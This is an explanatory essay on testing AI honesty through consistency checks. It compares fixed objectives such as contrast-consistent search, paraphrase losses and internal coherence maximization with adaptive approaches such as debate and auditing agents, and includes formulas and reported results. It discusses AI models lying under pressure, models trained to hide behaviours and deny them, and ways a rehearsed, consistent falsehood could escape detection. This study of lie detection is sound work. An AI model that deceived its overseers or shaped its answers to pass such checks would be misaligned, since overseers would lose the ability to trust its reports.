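# Adaptive Search for Contradictions versus Fixed Consistency Objectives in Testing AI Honesty

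## What can inconsistency reveal about whether an AI is honest?

A consistency test compares several answers from one AI system and looks for a set that cannot all be true. The tester does not need to know the right answer to any of the questions. This is useful with large language models because people ask them for things that nobody can easily check, such as a forecast, a reading of a long contract, or an explanation of what a piece of code does. If a model states a falsehood while internally representing the truth, the falsehood may contradict something else it says, which shows the tester that at least one of the statements is false.

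Researchers test AI models for inconsistency in two ways. Some write the rules of consistency beforehand, such as "a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values", and score the model against them over a large batch of questions. Others have a person or a second AI search for contradictions, choosing each question in light of the model's last answer. Both approaches rely on the same logic, which is much more useful for detecting falsehood than for judging honesty.

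### Truth, belief and assertion

Honesty concerns whether speakers believe what they assert, which is separate from whether the assertion is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates the difference with two examples. A man who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are no weapons. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by chance the comrade is there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

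*Truthful AI* (2021), a report on how to develop and govern AI that does not lie, puts the distinctions into logical notation, with S standing for any statement:

- Truthful: for all S, states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Undeluded: for all S, believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: for all S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

A system is dishonest when it asserts something that conflicts with what it represents as true. An honest system can still state falsehoods if some of its beliefs are false, but these are errors rather than dishonesty. A system that is honest and has only true beliefs must be truthful, since it states only what it believes.

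Philosophers and computer scientists still dispute whether language models have beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this dispute in *The MASK Benchmark* with a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that this answer agrees with its answers to related questions. They first raise a fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. They then ask about the same fact without pressure, using a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, two indirect questions. If the pressured answer differs from the belief, they count a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and count no lie.

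Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with the accuracy of a model's beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with its honesty by this measure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Still, they show that a test of factual knowledge cannot replace a test of honesty.

Under the working definition, however, a model that tells the same lie in response to both the neutral question and the pressured one would pass as honest but misinformed. *Truthful AI* raises the related worry that a system under a strict honesty rule could satisfy it by coming to believe the falsehood it states, and that training might unintentionally reward this. It concludes that the honesty of an arbitrary AI system is very hard to judge from outside.

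### What a contradiction proves

A man selling a used car tells a buyer on the phone that he has owned it since it was new. On Saturday, he tells her in person that he bought it from his brother-in-law, who drove it for three years. The buyer knows nothing about the car's history, but she can be certain that at least one of the two statements is false. She cannot tell which, and both could be false, for example if he bought the car at an auction. She also cannot be certain that he lied, because he may have confused this car with his last one.

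Suppose instead that he says "from new" both times. An honest first owner would say that. So would a liar who had settled on his story beforehand, and so would a man whose dealer had sold him a used car as new. The lack of a contradiction proves nothing by itself. How much it should reassure the buyer depends on how likely a liar was to slip under the questions that she asked, and Bayes' rule makes this exact:

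$$\frac{\Pr(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{no contradiction})}{\Pr(\text{honest}\mid\text{no contradiction})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{dishonest})}{\Pr(\text{honest})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{no contradiction}\mid\text{dishonest})}{\Pr(\text{no contradiction}\mid\text{honest})}$$

If an honest model never contradicts itself and a dishonest one does so with probability 10% under a given set of questions, finding no contradictions multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 0.9, which is weak evidence of honesty. If better questions raise the dishonest model's chance of contradicting itself to 90%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.1. Much of the debate over fixed checks and adaptive opponents is about how to raise that chance.

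Honest models also contradict themselves, because they make mistakes and because most of them generate text with some randomness. Inferring dishonesty from inconsistency therefore requires a further assumption. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) suggests that consistency tests might one day detect lies, and explicitly assumes that it is easier to give consistent answers when telling the truth. This is plausible for a liar who improvises, but much less so for one who has a complete false story ready or lies about a single isolated fact.

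### The general form of a consistency check

Fluri and his co-authors wanted to evaluate models on questions where humans cannot supply the correct answers, and they gave the consistency check a general form. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be inputs to a model $f$, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the correct answers, which exist but which nobody knows. A consistency check is a pair of relations, P and Q, such that whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the correct answers. People have to be able to verify both relations. The model counts as consistent on this check when its own answers stand in relation Q every time its inputs stand in relation P:

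$$\text{if } P(x_1,\dots,x_n), \text{ then } Q\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)$$

A violation is a set of answers that breaks the check, so that at least one of them is wrong.

Their example is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. A model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament. Winning implies surviving the group stage (P), so the probability of surviving it must be at least as high as the probability of winning (Q). If the model gives Argentina a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, we can tell before the tournament starts that the first number is too high, the second is too low, or both are wrong.

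Violations also come in sizes. For negation consistency, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, Fluri and colleagues measure

$$|\Pr(A) - (1 - \Pr(\text{not } A))|$$

A model that gives 70% to "over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035" and 50% to the opposite has a violation of 0.2, because the two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Paraphrase consistency requires a model to give the same answer to two wordings of one question, and the violation is the largest gap between its answers to any two wordings.

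They mostly use rules that hold without exception, so that every violation is a real fault, and they accept that they will miss faults that only looser rules would reveal. The guarantee is still only as good as P. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, paraphrase their forecasting questions, and then removed the bad paraphrases by hand. They concede that a reasonable reader may still take some of the remaining paraphrases to describe a different event, in which case the model's two different answers might both be right.

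One counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but proving that a model is consistent is computationally hard for most properties of interest. A model that passes a finite list of checks could still contradict itself on a question outside the list.

### The average and the worst case

The two approaches differ in what they do with the size of a violation. Write $v$ for that size, with $v = 0$ when the answers satisfy the check. A fixed consistency objective takes the average over a distribution $D$ of related questions, which the tester chooses before the model has answered anything:

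$$L_{\text{fixed}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_1,\dots,x_n)\sim D}\big[\,v(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))\,\big]$$

An adaptive opponent looks for the largest violation it can reach. Its strategy $\pi$ takes the questions and answers so far and produces the next question:

$$L_{\text{adaptive}}(f) = \max_{\pi}\; v(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_T)), \qquad x_{t+1} = \pi\big(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_t, f(x_t)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of questions that the opponent may ask.

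If a model is perfectly consistent on 999 of 1,000 pairs of questions and has a violation of 0.8 on the other, its average violation is 0.0008 and its maximum is 0.8. Anyone reading only the average would call the model consistent. A model that is dishonest about only one subject might produce these same results, which is the basic argument for using an opponent that searches for contradictions. The average is still useful because it estimates how often and how badly the model goes wrong on the chosen questions, which a single large contradiction can't show.

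Looking for the worst case doesn't require adapting to answers, because an opponent with unlimited time could try every combination of questions. Adapting helps when the number of questions is limited. The car buyer who hears "from new" can ask which dealer sold it, and then when that dealer first serviced it, and each reply narrows down where a false story would have to contradict itself. The maximum in the formula is also an ideal that no real opponent attains, so a result of "no contradiction found" depends on the opponent's skill as well as on the model.

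A fixed objective can be used for training as well as measurement. A method that minimises $L_{\text{fixed}}$ searches for something that passes and treats passing as a sign of truth, whereas the opponent looks for answers that fail and treats failure as a sign of falsehood. Inferring truth from passing is risky because a false story can also be consistent, as the car seller's rehearsed story shows.

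### Outputs, activations and the need for a judge

The best-known fixed consistency method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a small classifier, or probe, to give consistent readings for a statement and its negation. The best-known adaptive method is AI debate with cross-examination, in which two models argue and question each other in front of a judge. The two methods also examine different data. Debate works with outputs, the text that a model produces, while CCS works with activations, the numbers that pass through the network's inner layers as it processes text. If CCS caught a lie that debate missed, the reason might be either its fixed rule or its access to activations.

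Access to a model's internals can matter a good deal when testing for lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to recognise lies told by four language models. They separately varied how much of the model the probe could read, how many queries it had and how large the probe was. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, while deeper access was not, and extra data and computing power helped modestly. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the training data. The probes learned from labelled examples and used no consistency rule, so the numbers do not carry over to CCS. They still show that access itself affects results, so a difference between two methods cannot be attributed to their choice of questions unless access is held fixed.

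Separating the two variables gives four combinations:

| | Reads outputs | Reads activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | Negation and paraphrase checks on a model's forecasts | Contrast-consistent search (CCS) |
| Adaptive opponent | Debate with cross-examination | Nearly empty; the closest case is an investigator agent with tools for reading activations |

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that fit together under the model. It belongs in the top left cell because it uses the model's output probabilities.

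Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to filling the bottom right cell with *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model over many turns, deciding what to ask next based on the conversation. In some runs it also had tools, some of which read the model's activations. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only text, raised that to 58.0% by having a second AI write many different openings for the target model to continue. Tools that work on the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier targets, but elsewhere they made little difference or did harm.

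Even this does not really fit the cell, because the tools that read activations drew them from 50 generic prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance. The investigator could choose when to look but not what the target was processing. It was also looking for hidden habits, not violations of a consistency rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes agents that choose among such tools as they work. It reports no clear gains so far from activation oracles, which are models that put another model's activations into words. A method that fully fit the cell would choose each question based on the activations the previous one produced, and look for places where the internal reading and the model's answer disagree. One example would be a debater that could inspect its opponent's activations during the debate.

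A third difference is whether someone has to judge that a contradiction has occurred. For the World Cup forecast, a computer can detect one by comparing 50 with 40. Debate happens in ordinary language, so a debater can say that the two answers were about different things or that the question was ambiguous, and someone has to decide whether to accept that explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) defines judge-mediated debate as one in which participants argue before a judge, who decides which answer or claim is correct. It distinguishes this from schemes, also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote.

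Relying on a judge is a weakness, because a contradiction counts only if the judge recognises it, and a fluent debater may persuade the judge that a real contradiction is not one. Fixed checks also depend on human judgement, but earlier, when somebody confirms that two questions really are paraphrases or negations of each other. Some adaptive searches do not need a judge. Fluri and colleagues also ran one on chess programs, evolving positions to make the violation larger, and used a formula to measure it. They could do this because two mirror-image chess positions are equivalent by the rules of the game, whereas few pairs of English sentences are equivalent in so strict a sense.

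## How do fixed consistency objectives work?

A fixed objective needs many questions with a known relation to one another. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) produces them from a template. It adds "Yes" to one copy of a yes-or-no question and "No" to another, so exactly one of the two resulting statements is true. Nobody has to check that the second negates the first. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find out what a language model knows when its answers are unreliable. CCS trains only a probe and leaves the model unchanged.

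### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the tester first writes the contrast pair, where $x^+$ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ is "Are cats mammals? No". The model then processes each text separately, and the tester records its activations at the end of the text, usually from the last layer. This gives two long lists of numbers, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

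The two lists differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. To get rid of the first difference, CCS normalises each half of the data separately. It averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts, subtracts that average from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

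The subtraction removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common. The difference between true and false remains because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. If "Yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove that difference too. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the answers in their datasets.

The last step is to train the probe, which turns the normalised activations into a probability that the text is true:

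$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$. No labels are available to say which texts are true, so the training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

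The consistency loss is the violation of negation consistency, squared. The confidence loss is small only when at least one of the two texts gets a probability near 0. Four cases show why CCS needs both:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
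| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent but useless, and only the confidence loss penalises it. A probe that gives 0 to everything minimises the confidence loss, but the consistency loss penalises it for rejecting both a statement and its negation. The third row is close to what training aims for.

To answer a question, CCS averages the two readings, $\tfrac12[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)]$, which comes to 0.85 in the first row. But the total loss would be the same if the two probabilities in any row were swapped. A probe that reverses true and false therefore gets the same training loss as one that classifies them correctly. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy on the test set both ways and reported the higher figure. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

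They describe a way to identify the false group without that bit. Suppose the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups. If it has sorted them correctly, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" is false, and whichever group the probe assigns it to is the false group. The method works only if the model can represent the truth of combined statements, and they did not use it in their experiments.

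### What CCS achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive and choosing the more sensible ending to a story. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer the model gives the higher probability. Because models often lean towards one answer, they also used a calibrated version of zero-shot prompting that shifts the threshold so that half the predictions fall on each side.

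Averaged over five of the models, plain zero-shot prompting was right 62.8% of the time, calibrated zero-shot prompting 67.2% and CCS 71.2%. The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and that ceiling. CCS accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

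The consistency rule may have contributed little to this accuracy. The same paper tests a simpler method that takes the difference between the normalised activations in each pair and finds the direction in which those differences vary most. This method uses the contrast pairs but neither of the two losses, and it reached 70.1%, about one point less than the method with the losses.

The most important result for honesty comes from a test in which the researchers tried to mislead the models. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected a model to imitate the pattern and answer wrongly even if it represented the right answer internally. The absurd answers had little effect on most of the models, but in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy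 went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

There are two reasons for caution in interpreting this result as a probe detecting the truth while the model outputs something false. First, a prefix of *correct* answers had much the same effect on the models' outputs, so the incorrect one may have confused UnifiedQA simply by being unusual. Second, the result depended on which activations the probe used. CCS remained accurate on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the outputs did.

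These models also had no reason to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues say they knew of no suitable test involving models that actively lie, and they suggest one as future work. They add that CCS can succeed only if the model evaluates whether the input is true while processing it. A model capable of working out the answer might not do so when it reads the statement, and then its activations would contain nothing for the probe to find.

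### Paraphrase consistency as a measure and as a loss

Negation is one of many possible consistency rules. Before CCS, researchers were already using paraphrases in the same way, but to change the model itself instead of a probe.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. Patterns for the same kind of fact should get the same answer, as in "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". Their measure takes every pair of wordings for a fact (28 pairs if there are eight wordings) and counts how often the model fills both blanks with the same word.

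The best model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs, even though it could choose only from a list of plausible answers. It completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, which is correct, but "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. Its consistent answers could also be wrong. It attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft in all three wordings the researchers show.

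They also scored a trivial baseline that always gives the most common answer for each kind of fact. It is 100% consistent by construction and 23.1% accurate. Consistency was still somewhat related to knowledge. BERT-large gave matching answers on 65.2% of pairs for facts it got right in at least one wording, and on 48.1% for facts it never got right.

To turn the measure into something that a model can train on, Elazar and colleagues compared whole probability distributions instead of single answers. Let $Q_n$ and $Q_m$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate answers under two wordings. The loss adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, in both directions and over all pairs:

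$$L_c = \sum_{n<m} D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n)$$

Suppose one wording gives NBC 80% and ABC 20%, and the other gives NBC 40% and ABC 60%. The loss for this pair is about 0.72. It drops to zero if both wordings give NBC 80% or if both give ABC 100%, because the formula compares the two sets of probabilities without taking into account which network is correct.

They therefore combined the paraphrase loss with BERT's ordinary training loss, which trains the model to predict missing words. After training on three kinds of fact, the model's consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. The ordinary loss alone raised consistency to 60.9%, so the paraphrase loss accounts for roughly half of the gain. With the paraphrase loss alone, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that always giving the most common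 answer would have scored.

The models are old and small, but the problem is general. A consistency loss needs something else to make the answers match the facts. In CCS, this can only be the information already in the activations, since CCS doesn't change the model. For BERT, it was the ordinary training loss.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for that tie in the model's own predictions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant, and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. ICM searches for "True" and "False" labels for these claims that fit together, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

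The main part of the score is *mutual predictability*. ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and checks how probable the model makes the hidden one. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the whole set of claims $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The score is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea that the model already has. The trouble is that "True for everything" is also easy to predict. A second term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, therefore counts pairs of labels that break a stated logical rule, for example that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be correct. The full score is

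$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims about harmlessness:

- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

There are 16 ways to label four claims. The logical rule requires opposite labels for each claim and its reverse, which leaves four. Two of these are mixed, with one favouring honesty and hacking and the other favouring lying and correct code. In both, the model would have difficulty predicting one label from the rest. The remaining two are uniform, with one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and hacking. The logical rule doesn't distinguish between these two, but the first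 is more probable because of what the model has learned about the word "harmless". CCS provides no comparable way to identify which of its two groups is the true one.

Trying every possible set of labels is out of the question for thousands of claims, so ICM builds the set up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It draws another claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
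3. If the new label conflicts with an existing one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and picks the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the result if $U$ has gone up. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, it still keeps the result with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search proceeds.

At the starting temperature of 10, the search accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it does so less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad moves early helps the search escape groups of wrong labels that support one another. Step 3 is necessary because the logical term has little weight in the score. With $\alpha$ at its usual starting value of 50, raising the model's confidence in one label from 50% to 90% adds about 29 points, while a conflicting pair subtracts at most 2.

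#### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with Llama 3 models. In TruthfulQA, the model classifies answers as correct or incorrect, for questions on topics about which people often hold misconceptions. In GSM8K verification, it does the same for solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user. The table shows accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, with a CCS probe for comparison.

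| Task | Reference labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K verification | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are the benchmark's correct answers. For Alpaca, they are human annotators' preferences, one per example, which explains how ICM could beat them. ICM outperformed CCS by a wide margin on all three tasks, even though the CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two readings.

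The researchers write that they were at first very sceptical of results so close to those from real labels. They removed the labels from the file and reran the experiment, and one of them replicated the findings with different code. They could not rule out that Llama had seen the benchmarks in its original training, but they point out that the untrained models did little better than chance when asked directly, scoring about 60% on TruthfulQA and 48% on GSM8K.

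In further tests, removing ICM's logical rules made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always ended with the same label on every example. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's performance and that the rules mainly prevent this collapse. The search procedure may not be essential either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that a method needing much less computation gives labels of similar accuracy. The model labels the data, then labels it again with some of those labels as examples, and the process repeats.

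In another test, the researchers took the correct labels and randomly flipped some until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models trained on these labels performed worse than models trained on ICM's. This is probably because ICM's mistakes, unlike random ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. That helps performance, but a consistency check does not catch errors that agree with one another.

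#### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They then trained a reward model on these labels to score replies, and used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies. For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way with production-quality human labels.

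A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus graded the two assistants as equal on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. Of the two reward models behind the assistants, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate overall. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets, where most of the others stayed near chance. Equal grades are not evidence that the assistants are equally honest, since a reward model can grade only the appearance of a reply.

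ICM can bring out only ideas that are already salient to the model, meaning ones that the task readily calls up. Its designers demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe long inputs as a second limitation, because the labelled examples have to fit into the model's context. For the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, they got around this by fine-tuning on one part of the data and relabelling another. They also say that people still have to supply the task description or a set of principles, because ICM gives them little control over how the resulting model behaves.

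#### Where the supervision comes from

Both the successes and the poetry failure make sense if the supervision really comes from the text the model learned from. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the joint probability of all of a model's answers, which is the probability of the first times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that looking for coherent answers amounts to preferring answers that are easy to compress under the pretrained model. On their account, the method works when the pretrained model approximates well the process that generates the right answers.

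They treat ICM as closely related because it predicts each label from all the others instead of only from those before it. This means two unlikely labels can score well if each makes the other likely. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance that two claims are both false and a 1% chance that both are true. The joint probability strongly favours "both false". But once ICM has labelled one claim "True", the other is certain to be true as well, so "both true" gets the same mutual predictability score as "both false". This may be rare in practice, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with only wrong labels.

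Qiu and colleagues also classify debate as an exact case of coherence optimisation. Their theory covers which set of answers wins but does not specify who chooses the questions.

### Burns's case for unsupervised methods

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper and a co-author of the ICM paper, has argued more broadly for methods of this kind. The usual way to make a model truthful is to have people rate its answers, but this stops working once the model knows things the raters cannot check, because it then learns to say what the raters believe. Burns and colleagues add that a model might learn to lie about its own behaviour if human evaluators would disapprove of the truth.

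In an unsupervised method, no person decides whether an answer is right, so the procedure doesn't have to change when the model passes human level. Burns therefore argues that if CCS works on questions people can check, that is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't, whereas success with human ratings offers no such evidence.

Burns also argues that few of the things a model represents should obey the rules of logic, and that each further rule should eliminate more of them. With enough rules, only the truth might be left. He expects a few truth-like features to survive, such as "what a human would say". He guesses that one to three bits would be enough to pick out the model's own belief, and says that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

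He also suggests how to find some of those bits without labels. On a question that no human can answer, a feature that represents "what a human would say" should give a probability near 50%, while one that represents the model's own belief should give a probability near 0% or 100% if the model has learned the answer. A tester could therefore choose the feature that stays near 0% or 100% on very hard questions.

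Burns contrasted this programme with amplification and debate, which he saw as relying heavily on human feedback. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI assistants that handle parts of it, while debate relies on a judge. Burns doubted that human oversight would help much in specifying the properties that single out the truth.

The argument depends on several assumptions that the experiments do not establish, and Burns acknowledges most of them. He assumes that the model does not disguise its internal representations, which leaves out the most worrying kind of dishonesty. He also thinks that current models may represent only what people would call true, and that a separate feature for the model's own belief may appear only in more capable models. In that case, success on today's models would be weaker evidence about future models than one might expect from a method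 that needs no human judge.

ICM fits the argument less well than CCS does. Burns considered a pretrained model's outputs only weakly unsupervised, because they predict what people would write, so CCS avoided them. ICM uses those outputs to score its labels. Its much better results may therefore depend a good deal on human opinion, which the model learned from text instead of from raters.

The claim that a few consistency rules leave only a few candidate features is the easiest part of the case to test. Later researchers found that many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues stress-tested CCS and several other methods and found none of them reliable.

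## When does a fixed objective settle on something other than the model's belief?

Consistency rules eliminate features that break them, but they don't distinguish among the features that remain. Suppose a model represents both its own opinion of a film review and somebody else's. If both opinions satisfy the rule for negation, the CCS objective doesn't favor either. This is an identification problem, meaning that several answers fit the constraints equally well. Its severity depends on how many other features satisfy the rules and which of them training tends to find.

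### Any way of sorting the questions can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. The proof is short. Take a property that has nothing to do with truth, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd, and build a probe that gives the two halves of each contrast pair these readings:

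$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", which happens to be right. "Is Rome in Italy?" has 13, so it gives 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", which is wrong. Its loss is zero on both questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

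In the first line, the terms cancel. In the second, one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is always 0. The proof doesn't depend on what $h$ means, so it works for any other property. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to sort 1,000 questions into two groups, and each has a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem covers real probes, whose readings lie strictly between 0 and 1. Subtracting both readings from 1 reverses a probe's answers on any chosen set of questions. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01 because both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula gives a lower loss for readings near 0 but not for readings near 1. Farquhar and his co-authors regard this as a flaw, and their corrected formula gives both pairs the same loss. Even under the original formula, swapping the two readings on the chosen questions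 reverses the answers without changing the loss.

These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist mathematically, but not that training will find them, or even that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can use the number of letters only if the model's activations represent it in a suitable form. Which feature CCS finds therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and only experiments can identify it.

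### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and on two versions of the smaller T5-11B, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each setting. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which had nearly matched CCS in the original paper, and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. Both methods are simpler than CCS and don't use the consistency rule.

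The first experiment tested whether CCS, PCA and k-means could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, all three methods judged the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means mostly detected which word was present instead, and many of the 50 CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The effect was weaker on the instruction-tuned T5. PCA and k-means also still found the right answer on Chinchilla when the task was to identify the topics of short texts.

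Examples in real datasets don't usually end in random nouns, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion as her view of each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-tuned T5 required several repetitions.

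The probes ignore the review and may have found Alice's beliefs instead. The researchers offer a simpler explanation that fits equally well. Alice's opinion and the label at the end of the text both use the word "positive" or "negative", and the probes may only detect whether the two words match.

In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt included the topics she named for three other texts and an explanation that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla predicted the wrong answer Alice would give on these texts but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate, and so did the methods on the instruction-tuned T5. On the original T5, CCS mainly learned to detect whether a text was about a company, even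 without Alice's politics in the prompt, and its accuracy on the other topics was only about 60%.

This third result is the closest to a probe finding a character's beliefs, since the prompt never states the answer. But the evidence that probes can find such beliefs is limited. The same researchers also tried statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and mostly got inaccurate probes that disagreed with one another.

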